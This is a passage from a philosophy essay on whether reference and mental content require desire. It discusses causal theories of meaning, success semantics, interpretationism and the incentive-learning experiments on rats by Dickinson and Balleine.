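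To allow for error, Stampe appealed to normal conditions. A tree usually adds one ring a year, so twelve rings indicate twelve years. If the tree failed to grow one year, it is older than its rings indicate. In the same way, the farmer's symbol might mean whatever causes it in good light and at a reasonable distance. Fodor objected that this does not explain why the symbol should keep its daylight meaning at night, since it could equally mean "cow" by day and "cow or horse" after dark.

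Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) explains meaning in terms of information. On this account, according to *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, a guide hosted by California State University, Long Beach, a state represents a cow only if the probability of a cow, given that state, is 1. If horses cause one in fifty occurrences of a farmer's symbol for cows, and cows cause the rest, the probability of a cow given the symbol is only 0.98, while the probability of a cow or a horse is 1. The condition therefore gives the symbol the wrong meaning, "cow or horse," so applying it to a horse no longer counts as a mistake.

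Dretske replied that the condition applies only while someone is learning. A teacher makes sure that only cows activate the symbol during training, and if a horse activates it afterward, that is an error. Fodor objected that learning has no clear end. He added that a horse in the dark would have activated the symbol on the last day of training if one had been there, so the learner might equally have learned "cow or horse". If the teacher's wish to teach "cow" rules out "cow or horse", the theory depends on the teacher's intentional states.

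Devitt reports a further problem for both approaches and credits it to Peter Godfrey-Smith. Birds that hawks hunt often take fright at harmless birds and shadows. A false alarm does little harm, but a bird that fails to notice a hawk may be killed, so evolution favours a system that is usually wrong. The alarm state apparently represents a hawk, although most of its causes are not hawks even in perfectly normal conditions.

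### Cows, and horses in the dark

Fodor's own theory looks at how the different causes of a symbol depend on one another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, a symbol "X" means X if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
2. If any Ys that are not Xs actually cause "X"s by virtue of being Ys, they do so only because Xs cause "X"s, and the reverse is not true.
3. This dependence holds at a given time and is not just a matter of history.

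Fodor called the relation in condition 2 asymmetric dependence. If cows stopped setting off the farmer's symbol, horses in the dark would stop too, because they set it off only when she takes them for cows. But if horses stopped setting it off, perhaps because she had bought a torch, cows would still set it off. The horses' effect on the symbol depends on the cows' effect, but not the other way round. So the symbol means "cow", and it is a mistake when a horse sets it off.

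Condition 3 deals with cases like Ivan Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, yet salivating does not mean "food". Once the dog has learned the connection, the bell would still make it salivate for a while even if food no longer did, so the bell's effect depends on the food's effect only historically.

The theory never mentions desire. Because it relates kinds of things through laws, it also helps explain Brentano's point that people can think about what does not exist. There might be a law that unicorns would cause "unicorn" thoughts, even though there are no unicorns. But laws concern kinds, so the theory does not help explain thoughts about an individual that does not exist, such as Vulcan, a planet that astronomers once wrongly believed in.

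Causes that lie between the cow and the symbol are harder to deal with. Light from the cow makes a pattern on the farmer's retina, and the pattern sets off the symbol. Fodor's conditions must explain why the symbol means "cow" and not "cow-shaped pattern on the retina". Suppose for simplicity that there is only one such pattern. If cows changed their appearance, the pattern would still set off the symbol, but cows would not. If the pattern lost its effect, cows would lose theirs too. The effect of cows therefore depends on that of the pattern, but not the reverse, so Fodor's conditions wrongly imply that the symbol means the pattern. In reality a cow can produce countless patterns, as well as sounds and smells, and the farmer would still recognise cows if any one of these lost its effect. The conditions therefore don't make any single pattern the meaning. But they don't make cows the meaning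 either, because each pattern would keep its effect if cows looked different.

Fodor's conditions also fail to separate things that nobody can tell apart. Before chemists could distinguish jadeite from nephrite, either mineral would set off a "jade" symbol whenever the other did, so neither dependence was asymmetric. The same would be true of H₂O and XYZ in 1750 for anyone who had met both. Kripke's and Putnam's causal histories can separate such kinds, because a person's actual samples may all have been of one kind. Jesse Prinz combined the two ideas, as Artiga (2012) explains, by holding that a concept means dogs if it varies with dogs in a lawlike way and dogs were also its "incipient cause", the things that first led the person to form it.

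The most serious objection concerns where the asymmetry comes from. Why would horses set off the farmer's symbol only because cows do? Fodor cannot give the natural answer, that the symbol means "cow" and she mistook the horse for one, because meaning is what he set out to explain. Putnam makes a similar complaint about the question of what would happen if cats did not cause people to say "cat". Putnam can answer it by supposing that the word refers to something else, but that takes reference for granted. Without that supposition, he thinks, some of the answers go against Fodor. People who pretend to be soldiers cause others to say "soldier". If they did not, that would probably be because the word had a different meaning, in which case real soldiers would not cause it either, and the dependence would run both ways.

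Fodor wanted to refute philosophers who held that no natural process could produce intentionality. A possible process would be enough, so he did not think he had to show that human minds contain these asymmetries. Devitt finds this strange in a theory of how minds actually work, but he agrees that the asymmetries would explain reference if they existed. One coherent theory would also be enough to answer Müller, even if human brains work differently. Whether Fodor's theory is coherent depends on whether his asymmetries can exist without meanings to produce them, and nobody seems to have settled that.

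### What else could settle it

Lewis's solution relies on the things words refer to. Some classes reflect real similarities and differences, but most are arbitrary jumbles. Silver things form a better class than metal things, which form a better class than green things. The coffee in Lewis's cup, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe together make a poor object, though he can refer to it if he tries. Lewis proposed that the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between making speakers' beliefs true and assigning their words natural things and classes. Speakers don't have to know or want this, because the similarities exist whether or not they do.

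Lewis's proposal to favour natural classes makes no difference in the world of the cherry and the bead, since "made of glass" is as natural as "edible" and "lighter" is as natural as "heavier". It matters a great deal in a world with many foods. If someone swaps one cherry with one bead, "edible" then covers that bead and everything edible except that cherry. Lewis's proposal rules out such a class. It also counts against "horse or cow", but it does not obviously favour "horse" over "mammal", which is also a natural kind.

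Causes can help to separate those. Robert Rupert combined the two ideas in a theory that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in detail. For Rupert, a symbol for a natural kind means the kind that sets it off most reliably. Suppose the farmer's symbol became active in four of her six encounters with horses and all three with cows. Horses set it off more often in total, but cows did so every time, so it means "cow". Mammals in general set it off less reliably still. Rupert applies this only where the person has no intentions about what the symbol covers, so he allows that intentions can fix reference but does not require them.

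Rupert's theory has odd results of its own. The question "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" may make a city child think of pigs more reliably than pigs do. If questions count as a natural kind, the child's symbol for pigs would then mean the question. Still, the theory shows how much a system could settle about reference without any desire. Some uncertainty about reference may remain whatever one adds. Lewis conceded that a rabbit's parts, while still attached to it, are only a little less eligible as referents than the rabbit itself. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan argued that existing theories based on information or biological function cannot pick out contents as precise as those we normally attribute to thoughts.

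The argument from open reference shows that a bare causal connection is not enough to fix what a symbol refers to, but not that the missing element is a desire. That element could be an asymmetry between laws, the naturalness of some kinds, a biological function, or a combination of these.

The case that reference requires desire is strongest when a symbol has both near and distant causes. A calf that wants milk needs the cow, not the pattern the cow makes on its retina, so its desire gives a reason to treat the cow as what its symbol is about. A biological function might provide the same reason, because the calf's survival also depends on the cow.

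The calf's desire for milk helps here, rather than a desire to refer, because only a creature that can already think about a thing can want to refer to it. But the desire for milk has an object too, and that object can be swapped for another just as Putnam swapped the referents of words.

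## The charge of circularity

The charge of circularity is that desire cannot explain content, because a desire itself has content. A calf's desire, for example, is already about milk, so using it to explain how a symbol comes to be about milk seems to assume what needed explaining.

The charge combines two complaints. If a symbol gets its content from a desire, and the desire gets its content from something else, the explanation is incomplete, but someone may still complete it. If the desire gets its content from that same symbol, or from the beliefs the symbol appears in, the explanation is circular. Which complaint is fair depends on what desire has to explain.

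### Flashing headlights

Desires can help explain the meaning of public words without circularity, as they do in Grice's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* illustrates the theory with two drivers at night. One flashes her headlights at the other, whose lights are off. She intends him to believe that his lights are off, partly because he recognises that she intends this, and the drivers need no shared code for this to work.

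Sentences get their meaning from what speakers regularly do with them. In Grice's later version, a sentence means that the door is closed if members of a group have a practice of uttering it when they want a hearer to think they believe the door is closed. Nobody could learn a separate practice for each of infinitely many sentences, so Grice derived these practices from simpler ones for words and ways of combining them. On one reading, the practice for "tiger" is to use it to refer to tigers. This is close to the desire to refer that Müller finds behind "gold".

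Explaining meaning through desire is not circular as long as people can want to warn a friend about a tiger before they have a word for tigers, though the content of that desire still needs explaining.

Desires that come before language may not explain the meaning of every word. Pautz (2021) argues that nobody without a public language could believe that there are at least 1,920,762,973 people on Earth. He imagines Sally, an ancestor of ours who lived before language. A mechanism in her brain makes her scratch her head whenever exactly that many grains of sand lie in front of her. She still has no idea how many grains there are, because all she sees is a lot of sand. Pautz suggests that simple beliefs come before language, while people have more sophisticated ones by understanding and accepting sentences. If he is right, desires can come before words such as "tiger" and "cherry", but a desire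 to talk about that number could not first give the number word its meaning.

### Where the circle closes

Desire has to explain more in Müller's argument, because the argument concerns the symbols a mind computes with. If desires are stored sentences, as Fodor holds, a desire is about cherries because it contains a symbol that means cherries. Using the desire to explain what the symbol means would then be circular.

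Müller can avoid this version of the circle, since he suggests that desire is not computational and so need not consist of symbols. He then needs another account of what makes a desire about cherries. The obvious one is that an agent wants cherries if it does what it takes to get them. But what the agent does also depends on its beliefs. It reaches left for a cherry only if it believes there is one on the left. This account of the desire's content therefore relies on the content of a belief, which makes it circular if the belief's content was supposed to come from desire.

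Two principles make the dependence explicit:

1. A belief's truth condition is the condition that guarantees that the actions it prompts will fulfil the desires behind them.
2. A desire's satisfaction condition is the result that the actions it prompts are sure to have if the beliefs behind them are true.

The first principle is the core of success semantics, a theory that goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, attributes versions of both principles to Jamie Whyte. Stanley, in *"Assertion" and Intentionality*, quotes a similar pair from Robert Stalnaker.

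Both principles fit the agent and its cherry. The belief that makes the agent reach left is true if there is a cherry on the left, and the agent gets a cherry by reaching left for the same reason. An agent might also succeed by luck: it might wrongly think the cherry is on its left, confuse left with right, and get the cherry anyway. This is not a counterexample, because the first principle concerns what would guarantee success whenever an agent acts on a belief of that type, and two mistakes that happen to cancel out don't guarantee success.

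An action's success also usually depends on more than one belief. Reaching left gets the agent a cherry only if the agent is also right that no pane of glass is in the way. The first principle must therefore add "assuming that the agent's other beliefs are true", which uses truth to explain truth. Papineau (1993) answers in *The Teleological Theory of Representation* that one should apply the principle to all of an agent's beliefs at once, as one solves simultaneous equations. That deals with the other beliefs, but the first principle still takes for granted what would fulfil the agent's desires.

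### One equation, two unknowns

The second principle cannot supply this missing information, because it takes for granted what would make the agent's beliefs true. Papineau compares the pair to "a single equation with two unknowns". Someone who knows only that *x* + *y* = 10 can rewrite this as *x* = 10 − *y* and as *y* = 10 − *x*, but still has one equation. The numbers could be 3 and 7, or 4 and 6. In the same way, let *T* be the belief's truth condition and *S* the desire's satisfaction condition. Both principles amount to this:

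If *T* holds, the action brings about *S*.

Suppose the agent's belief and desire together make it reach left and take whatever is there. On the ordinary interpretation, it believes there is a cherry on the left and wants a cherry. On a swapped interpretation, it believes there is a glass bead on the left and wants a glass bead.

| What is on the left | Ordinary interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
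|---|---|---|
| A cherry | Belief true, desire fulfilled | Belief false, desire unfulfilled |
| A bead | Belief false, desire unfulfilled | Belief true, desire fulfilled |

Truth and fulfilment go together in every case, so both interpretations satisfy both principles. A mixed interpretation, on which the agent believes there is a cherry on the left but wants a bead, does not, because a cherry on the left would make the belief true but leave the desire unfulfilled. The principles therefore require the belief and the desire to match, but they don't determine what either is about.

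Adding more beliefs and desires does not help if the swap is applied to all of them. A liking for juicy things becomes a liking for glassy things, and biting a bead does produce a glassy mouthful. A real agent that bit a bead would probably spit it out and keep looking, which suggests that it wanted a cherry. But appealing to this behaviour adds something to the two principles, since neither covers what happens after an agent gets what it wants.

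One could also fix the content of the belief first. Stalnaker, as Stanley explains, adds a causal condition. An agent believes that P if it is in a state that, under optimal conditions, it would be in only if P were true, and because P was true. In good light, cherries put the agent in this state and beads do not, so the belief is about cherries. By the second principle, the desire is about cherries too. This breaks the circle if someone can specify optimal conditions without mentioning content, which causal theories had trouble doing.

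It also reverses the order that Müller's suggestion requires, because the desire now gets its content from the belief. Desire still plays a role in Stalnaker's theory, where a state counts as a belief because it works with desires to guide action. The rings of a tree indicate its age, but they don't work this way and so aren't beliefs. On this view, a creature without desires would have no beliefs, but it could still have states that carry information about the world.

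### Defining belief and desire together

Philosophers have a standard way to define terms that depend on one another, named after Ramsey, Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis. Suppose a detective defines the lookout as the person who signalled to the burglar, and the burglar as the person who climbed in when the lookout signalled. Each definition uses the other term. The detective can avoid this by claiming that there are two people, *X* and *Y*, such that *X* signalled to *Y* and *Y* then climbed in. This claim doesn't use the word "lookout" or "burglar", and if exactly one pair of people fits it, the detective can call *X* the lookout and *Y* the burglar.

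The same method works for belief and desire. The claim becomes that there are two kinds of state, *X* and *Y*, and that each *X* has a condition *T* and each *Y* a condition *S*, such that an *X* and a *Y* together cause actions that bring about *S* if *T* holds. The definitions are no longer circular, because this claim doesn't use the words "belief", "desire", "true" or "fulfilled".

Too many pairs of conditions fit this description. *T* could be a cherry's being on the left and *S* the agent's having a cherry, or both conditions could involve a bead. The detective would have a similar problem if a dozen pairs of people had signalled and climbed in that night. Terms can be defined jointly, so their mutual dependence is no fault in itself, but the description has to be rich enough to single out one answer.

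Papineau's discussion of functionalism, the view that mental states are whatever plays a certain causal role between perception and behaviour, helps explain why this description is so thin. An agent that wants *G* and believes that doing *F* will produce *G* will do *F*. Predicting this requires only that the belief and the desire carry the same label, which could be a number instead of *G*. Content matters when one explains why the agent *succeeds*, since that depends on what is actually on the left. But even explanations of success don't rule out the bead interpretation, because it counts different occasions as successes.

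A fuller description could mention the agent's senses, bodily needs or evolutionary history, and this might rule out the bead. But then the added detail fixes the content, and someone who thinks desire comes first has to show that this detail concerns desire.

### The best overall interpretation

Interpretationists accept that neither belief nor desire comes first. They hold that an agent has whatever beliefs and desires the best overall interpretation assigns to it. Lewis (1974) imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what causes what, and has to work out his beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. In a 1983 postscript, Lewis said the task was to "solve for the facts about him as a person". His solution adds the constraints that the interpretation should make Karl's behaviour rational and give him beliefs and desires that it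 would make sense for someone with his life to have.

In Pautz's example, Sally sees a ripe tomato and picks it. One interpretation is that she believes a tomato is there and wants to eat it. Another is that she believes a chunk of mud is there and wants to eat mud. Both explain her reaching equally well, but the second gives her a belief that conflicts with what she sees and a desire that there is little reason to have. The tomato interpretation therefore makes better sense of her, and by the same reasoning the cherry interpretation makes better sense of the agent than the bead interpretation does.

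This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, since people do seem to work out a person's beliefs and desires together. A critic might object that only minds interpret, so what an agent's states mean would depend on what an interpreter's states mean. Interpretationists can reply that a best interpretation may exist even if nobody ever works it out, just as a long sum has a right answer before anyone calculates it.

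The starting point is harder to defend. Williams, a philosopher who has developed Lewis's approach, selects the interpretation that best rationalises what an agent is disposed to do given its evidence. But evidence and intentions to act already have content, so the account explains how the content of perceptions and intentions gives rise to the content of beliefs and desires. Williams states openly that it does not explain how representation arises from things that do not represent. Neither Williams nor Pautz starts with desire. According to Pautz, Williams takes a biological account of what perceptions are about from the philosopher Karen Neander, while Pautz would start with conscious experience.

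The best interpretation may also leave a good deal undetermined. Suppose an agent prefers cherries to plums and plums to nothing, and an interpreter gives these desires strengths of 3, 2 and 1. As Williams points out, adding the same amount to every strength, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change which option ranks highest. Strengths of 103, 102 and 101 predict the same choices, even when the agent must choose between uncertain outcomes. So an agent that picks the best of several things it loves can make exactly the same choices as one that picks the least bad of several things it hates. Williams would use facts about pleasure and pain to tell them apart. Lewis had his own extra constraints for belief. According to the blog post *Stalnaker on Lewis on Intentionality*, he held that what a perception contributes to an agent's beliefs depends mainly on what caused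 it.

Donald Davidson's version has a different problem. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* reports that Davidson started with the sentences a speaker holds true, and claimed that only creatures that communicate with others can think. On that view, Sally has no beliefs or desires, and neither does a newborn baby that seems to want milk. A creature could then not have desires before it has meaningful words.

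Interpretationism therefore supports Müller's view less than it first seems to. It supports the idea that belief needs desire, but it equally implies that desire needs belief. It also gives no special reason to exclude computers, since interpreting a machine as having beliefs and desires might make the best sense of its behaviour.

### Where an explanation could start

One response to the charge is to accept some content as basic, without explaining it. Davidson comes close to this in *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action*. He thinks it is too much to ask for a reduction of belief, desire and meaning to something neurological or behavioural, and he denies that one can analyse any of the three in terms of the other two. This position is respectable, because every explanation stops somewhere, but it does not help Müller, since a computationalist can also take the content of some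 symbols as basic.

A more ambitious response is to explain what some desires, called basic desires, are for without mentioning the content of any belief. The first principle could then help to work out what beliefs are about. Whyte tried to do this by appealing to the way getting what one wants reinforces behaviour. Papineau appealed to the results that natural selection or learning favoured a desire for producing. Either account would have to show that the desire is for the cherry and not the bead, without assuming that the agent already represents cherries.

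The remaining possibility is that the first desires, or whatever came before them, had no content. Some philosophers of biology and mind, known as enactivists, think that a simple living thing can be aimed at something in its surroundings without representing it truly or falsely. An account that starts there avoids the charge of circularity because it assumes no content. It must still explain how something that cannot be true or false gives rise to beliefs that can.

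## How reward and learning could give a desire its object

Frank Ramsey's original example of what became success semantics was a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. In a 1927 passage quoted in Nanay's *Success semantics* (2012), Ramsey points out that avoiding these caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous. He suggests that when the usefulness of actions depends on a condition in this way, the actions amount to a belief that the condition holds. On this view, the chicken believes that the caterpillars are poisonous, and its belief is true if they are.

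The chicken needs no words for this belief, which it got from a few bad meals. But whether an action is useful depends on what the chicken wants. If it wanted to be ill, avoiding poisonous caterpillars would be no use. Ramsey's account of belief therefore needs a separate account of what the chicken wants.

A theory of basic desires has to identify which effects of an action the agent wanted, and this is difficult because every action has many effects. When an agent eats a cherry, its mouth fills with juice, its blood sugar rises, the tree has one fewer cherry, and a stone drops to the ground. The agent wanted one or two of these effects and was indifferent to the rest.

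### What ends a desire, and what an animal repeats

Bertrand Russell proposed in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921) that an animal desires whatever ends its restlessness. A hungry animal, for example, is restless until it finds food, and then it settles down. One attraction of this view is that it allows people to be wrong about their own desires, as when someone who thought she wanted a new house moves and is still restless.

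Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that if he wanted an apple and someone took away his appetite by punching him in the stomach, Russell's theory would imply that he had wanted the punch. Russell excluded accidental interruptions, but he needed a way to tell an interruption from a fulfilment, and the obvious way is to ask what the animal wanted. Chandler adds that a glass of sour milk can end a desire for food, and a lifetime of failure can end an ambition.

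In 1991 Jamie Whyte added a further requirement, which concerns what the animal does next time. As Chandler reconstructs it, a basic desire is for an outcome if two things are true:

1. The desire causes an action, the action brings about the outcome, and the outcome makes the desire go away.
2. Because the desire went away, it is more likely to cause the same action when it returns.

Sour milk or a blow to the stomach may end a desire for cherries, but neither encourages the agent to repeat whatever led to it. Eating a cherry ends the desire and also makes the agent more likely to return to the same tree.

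This requirement weakens the charge of circularity, because an observer can count how often an animal repeats an action without knowing what any of its states are about. It also rules out the bead interpretation, since biting a bead doesn't make an agent keener to reach for beads.

Whyte's account works less well for distinguishing among the events that lead to the end of a desire. The agent grasps the cherry, chews it, tastes it and absorbs the sugar. Each of these events helps to end the desire, and each happens before the agent becomes more likely to repeat what it did. The account excludes the blow, but it doesn't determine whether the desire was for the cherry, the taste or the sugar. Causal theories had the same trouble distinguishing the cow from the pattern on the farmer's retina.

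### Cherries in a handbag

Whyte himself raised two counterexamples. Suppose a woman wants to have some cherries, and someone slips a few into her handbag while she isn't looking. Her desire is fulfilled, but she hasn't noticed, so she goes on wanting cherries and doesn't become more likely to repeat anything she did. In the other example, she wants to eat real cherries, perhaps because she thinks they are healthier, and a shop sells her convincing imitations. She eats them, stops wanting cherries and goes back to the same shop the next week, although she never got what she wanted.

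The natural reply is that conditions weren't normal. Whyte saw that it would be circular to define normal conditions as those in which a desire goes away when and only when the agent gets what it wants. He also could not define them as the usual conditions, because mistakes can be usual, as they are for birds that keep fleeing from harmless shadows. He proposed instead that a desire is for whatever would still end it and encourage the action however much the agent's perception improved. With sharper senses, the woman would notice the cherries in her bag and reject the imitations.

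Anandi Hattiangadi objected in 2007 that nobody can say what counts as an improvement without making assumptions about what the agent wants. Whyte's reply is to count any new ability to tell things apart as an improvement, whether or not it helps the agent get anything. That definition doesn't mention desires, but it includes abilities unrelated to what the agent wants now, and some of these might change what the agent wants. A man who trains his palate may stop enjoying the cheap wine he used to buy, but it doesn't follow that cheap wine wasn't what he wanted before. To exclude such cases, Whyte would have to say which differences matter to the agent, and that comes close to saying what the agent wants. So Hattiangadi's objection succeeds, though it needs more argument than she seems to have thought.

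### Starting with thirst and itches

*Success Semantics*, a master's thesis by Shojaeenejad (2017), keeps Whyte's requirements but applies them to simpler desires. Whether a desire to have cherries goes away depends on whether the agent thinks it has any. But a person with an itch wants a certain feeling, and getting that feeling ends the desire whatever the person believes. Shojaeenejad calls these "immediate desires", and their objects are states of the agent itself, such as tastes, pleasures and relief from pain.

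If the inclination is for the taste of cherries, neither of Whyte's cases is a counterexample. An imitation that tastes the same fulfils the inclination, so the agent hasn't made a mistake. Cherries unnoticed in a handbag produce no taste, so they don't fulfil it. There is no need to ask what would happen if the agent's senses improved.

Shojaeenejad builds the rest of the mind on these inclinations, one level at a time:

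1. A sensory inclination is for the inner state that ends it and encourages the action that led there.
2. The simplest beliefs are true in whatever conditions make the actions they prompt more likely to fulfil the agent's sensory inclinations.
3. A more complex desire is for the result that its actions would probably have if those simple beliefs were true.
4. More complex beliefs get their truth conditions from the more complex desires, and so on upwards.

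By the second step, an agent whose basic desires are all for its own sensations can already think about other things. When an agent with an inclination for the taste of cherries reaches left, whether it gets the taste depends on what is there. So the belief that made it reach left is about something on the left, even though the inclination was for something in its mouth.

However, the belief is true whether there is a cherry or a good imitation on the left. The beliefs of an agent that only ever wants tastes could still come to distinguish the two if the difference affects what it tastes later. For example, if the agent plants cherry stones to get more fruit, a belief that leads it to plant a plastic stone is false, because the stone won't grow.

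The theory has more trouble explaining desires for things that would never affect the agent's sensations. Whyte mentions people who want to be cremated, or who want their distant descendants to prosper. A person who wants to be cremated can write a will, and by the third step her desire is for whatever the will would bring about if her beliefs were true, including her beliefs about what will happen after her death. But on this theory, the truth conditions of beliefs ultimately come from what would give someone the right sensations, and she will have no sensations after she dies. Perhaps enough further steps would solve this, but it isn't obvious how.

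It is also somewhat unclear which inner state an inclination is for. Drinking relieves thirst within minutes, before the body has absorbed most of the water. Whyte's requirements therefore suggest that thirst is for the feeling of drinking rather than a restored water balance. That may be right, but a biologist asked what thirst is for would probably say it is for restoring the water balance.

### Can the construction reach other desires?

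Chandler argues that Whyte cannot use what basic desires are for to work out what any other desire is for. According to Whyte, a belief's truth condition is what would make an action succeed, whichever desire the belief works with. Suppose we know what one basic desire is for and want to find the truth condition of a belief that works with it. If the belief works with no other desire, we can find its truth condition, but knowing it won't help us work out what any other desire is for. If the belief also works with other desires, we need to know what they are for as well, and we don't know that yet.

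Suppose one belief makes an agent reach left both when it wants the taste of cherries and when it wants to give a friend a real cherry. The first desire requires only that something on the left tastes of cherry, while the second requires a real cherry there. Whyte's principle says that the belief's truth condition must guarantee that both requirements are met. If we know only what the first desire is for, the truth condition could be that something on the left tastes of cherry, or it could be something stronger, such as that a cherry is on the left. To decide, we need to know what the second desire is for, but we were supposed to work that out from the truth condition.

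Shojaeenejad's version avoids Chandler's objection because it has the sensory inclinations alone fix the truth conditions of the simplest beliefs. We can therefore determine those truth conditions without first knowing the agent's other desires.

But in the same example, if the taste alone fixes *T*, the belief is true whenever something on the left tastes of cherry. When the agent acts on this belief to please its friend, the truth of the belief can ensure only that the friend gets something that tastes of cherry. So the theory wrongly implies that this is all the agent wanted to give. One could let the second desire help to fix *T*, but then Chandler's objection returns. One could also suppose that the agent has a separate belief that the thing is a real cherry. But if that belief works only with the desire to give a real cherry, each has to get its content from the other.

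The best response is probably to look for an interpretation that fits all the agent's beliefs and desires at once, as Papineau suggested for beliefs, instead of working one level at a time. The objects of the sensory inclinations would already be settled. That would rule out swapping cherries for beads throughout, since beads don't have the right taste, but it might not rule out swapping real cherries for perfect imitations.

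### Reaching for an apple

Nanay thinks that success semantics should try to explain much less. One of his reasons is that true beliefs don't guarantee success. Someone may correctly believe that the biscuits are in the kitchen cupboard and still fail to get one because the door is locked. Whyte answered that people who act also believe that nothing will get in their way, and that this belief is false if the door is locked.

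Nanay replies that people need no such belief to act. They must lack the belief that something will stop them, but they can lack it without believing that nothing will, and they often try things they expect may fail. Whyte could define the extra belief as whatever else must be true, besides the other beliefs, for the action to succeed. But then the action succeeds by definition when all the beliefs are true, so the theory is uninformative.

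Nanay keeps the link between content and success only for what he calls pragmatic representations, the states that directly guide a movement. To pick up an apple, a person has to represent roughly its position, size and weight, or the hand will go to the wrong place, open too little or lift too hard.

Nanay argues that such states are not beliefs. His main example is a science museum demonstration in which visitors put on goggles that shift everything they see to the left and try to throw a ball into a basket. They miss at first and improve with practice. When they take the goggles off, they miss again until they readjust. During this second round of practice, he says, they see the basket in front of them all along and their beliefs about where it is stay the same, but the state that guides the throw changes. He also cites experiments in which a ring of smaller discs made a disc look larger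 than it was but hardly affected how wide people opened their fingers to pick it up. Other researchers have questioned how those experiments were set up.

For Nanay, a pragmatic representation is correct in those conditions that make the action it guides more likely to succeed, whatever else is going on in the agent's mind. This independence separates it from a belief, since being right about the biscuits helps only if the person isn't also badly wrong about something else. Being right about the position and size of an apple improves the chance of grasping it regardless of the person's other mistakes. It doesn't improve the chance of lifting the apple in the same way, because the person might be quite wrong about how to lift things. So the representation is about what matters for grasping.

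This avoids the standard objections, and it plausibly applies to other animals, since they also chase prey and run from predators. But the contents are very limited. Slapping Cary Grant takes the same movement as slapping Archibald Leach, which was Grant's real name. Nanay accepts that the pragmatic representation is also the same, because it covers only where the face is and how it is turned.

The account also takes the action's goal for granted. If a hand closes on a bead, the action has succeeded only if the agent was reaching for a bead and not, say, a cherry. Nanay leaves the goal to be set by more complex states, such as intentions and beliefs. His theory is therefore a plausible account of how movements get their aim once an agent has a goal, but it doesn't explain where the goal comes from.

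### What thirst makes rewarding

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske gave an account of desire that Chandler describes as similar to Whyte's. Dretske's basic desires are inner states that make certain outcomes rewarding, and each is a desire for whatever it makes rewarding. A thirsty rat that gets water for pressing a lever will press it more, but a rat that has just drunk its fill will not. Thirst makes water rewarding, so on Dretske's account thirst is a desire for water.

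Unlike Whyte, Dretske doesn't require that getting the object of a desire end the desire. This is an advantage because getting what we want doesn't always end the wanting. Eating one salted nut, for example, usually makes people want another. His account also allows a desire to have an object the animal has never encountered. A newborn's hunger could already be for milk, even if the baby has no idea of milk, because milk *would* reward whatever the baby did to get it.

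Dretske combined this with an explanation of belief. Suppose that something in the rat's brain becomes active when a lever is present. If pressing brings water, learning connects this state to the movement of pressing because the state indicated a lever. From then on, Dretske held, the state has the function of indicating levers, and it can go wrong if something else sets it off. So an individual's history of reward could turn a mere indicator into something that can be true or false. Neither the reward nor the indicator begins as a belief, so this is the kind of process that step 5 of Müller's argument rules out.

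Dretske's account has some of the same limits as the others. A perfect imitation cherry is as rewarding as a real one, so his basic desires do not distinguish them. If hunger makes a food rewarding, a hungry animal might go after that food automatically, or it might first have to learn, while hungry, what the food is like. The account leaves this question open, but experiments can answer it.

### Rats that had to learn what to want

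The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine investigated this with their colleagues from the late 1980s onwards. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, describe the central experiment, which Balleine published in 1992. He trained rats that were not hungry to press a lever for a food they had never eaten. He then made them hungry and let them press the lever again without food, so nothing they ate during the test could affect the result.

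Hunger did not make the rats press more unless they had already eaten the food while hungry. Similarly, rats that had learned to press while hungry kept pressing at the same rate when full, unless they had previously eaten the food when full. Dickinson and Balleine call this process incentive learning, because the animal learns how much an outcome is worth to it in a given bodily state.

Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, found the same pattern with thirst. Their 32 rats spent six days alternating between free access to water and 22.5 hours without it. Half tried a flavoured drink on the days when they were thirsty, and the other half on the days when they were not. All of them then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for that drink. Before the test, half of the rats in each group drank as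 much water as they wanted. During the thirty-minute test, the lever delivered nothing. The table gives the average number of presses as a percentage of the number in the last training session.

| Before training, the rat had tried the drink | Tested while thirsty | Tested after free access to water |
|---|---|---|
| only while thirsty | 53% | 107% |
| only while not thirsty | 66% | 40% |

The rats that were no longer thirsty pressed less only if they had already tried the drink when not thirsty. When the lever began to deliver the drink again, both groups that had had free water fell to less than 80% of their training level, while the thirsty rats pressed at 85% or more. So the loss of thirst made the drink less rewarding straight away, but rats that had never tried it when not thirsty did not work less hard for it until the lever delivered it again.

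In a second experiment, 36 rats learned to press a lever for one drink and pull a chain for another. They had tried one drink while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. When they were no longer thirsty, they cut back mainly on the action that had earned the drink they had tried while not thirsty. A general loss of energy would have affected both actions equally, so the rats must have learned something about the particular drink.

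Lopez and Paredes-Olay then tested an increase in thirst in four groups of seven rats. Thirst raised pressing only in rats that had tried the drink while thirsty. These rats had also pressed faster at the end of training (6.2 presses a minute, compared with 4.2 for the thirsty rats without that experience), but the difference on the test remained when the researchers allowed for this. The groups are small, so the consistency across studies matters more than any single result. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, had already confirmed the finding for rats that were less hungry than before.

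People may have to learn something similar. The LessWrong forum post *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* reports that its author's children get grumpy rather than hungry when they miss a meal, and are amazed when they finally take a bite. This is an anecdote, but many parents will recognise it.

### Salt, and actions close to the food

Hunger does affect some behaviour without this kind of learning. In Balleine's experiment, the rats had to press the lever and then push open a flap to get the food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) report in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* that a change in hunger affected how often rats pushed the flap even when it did not affect how often they pressed the lever.

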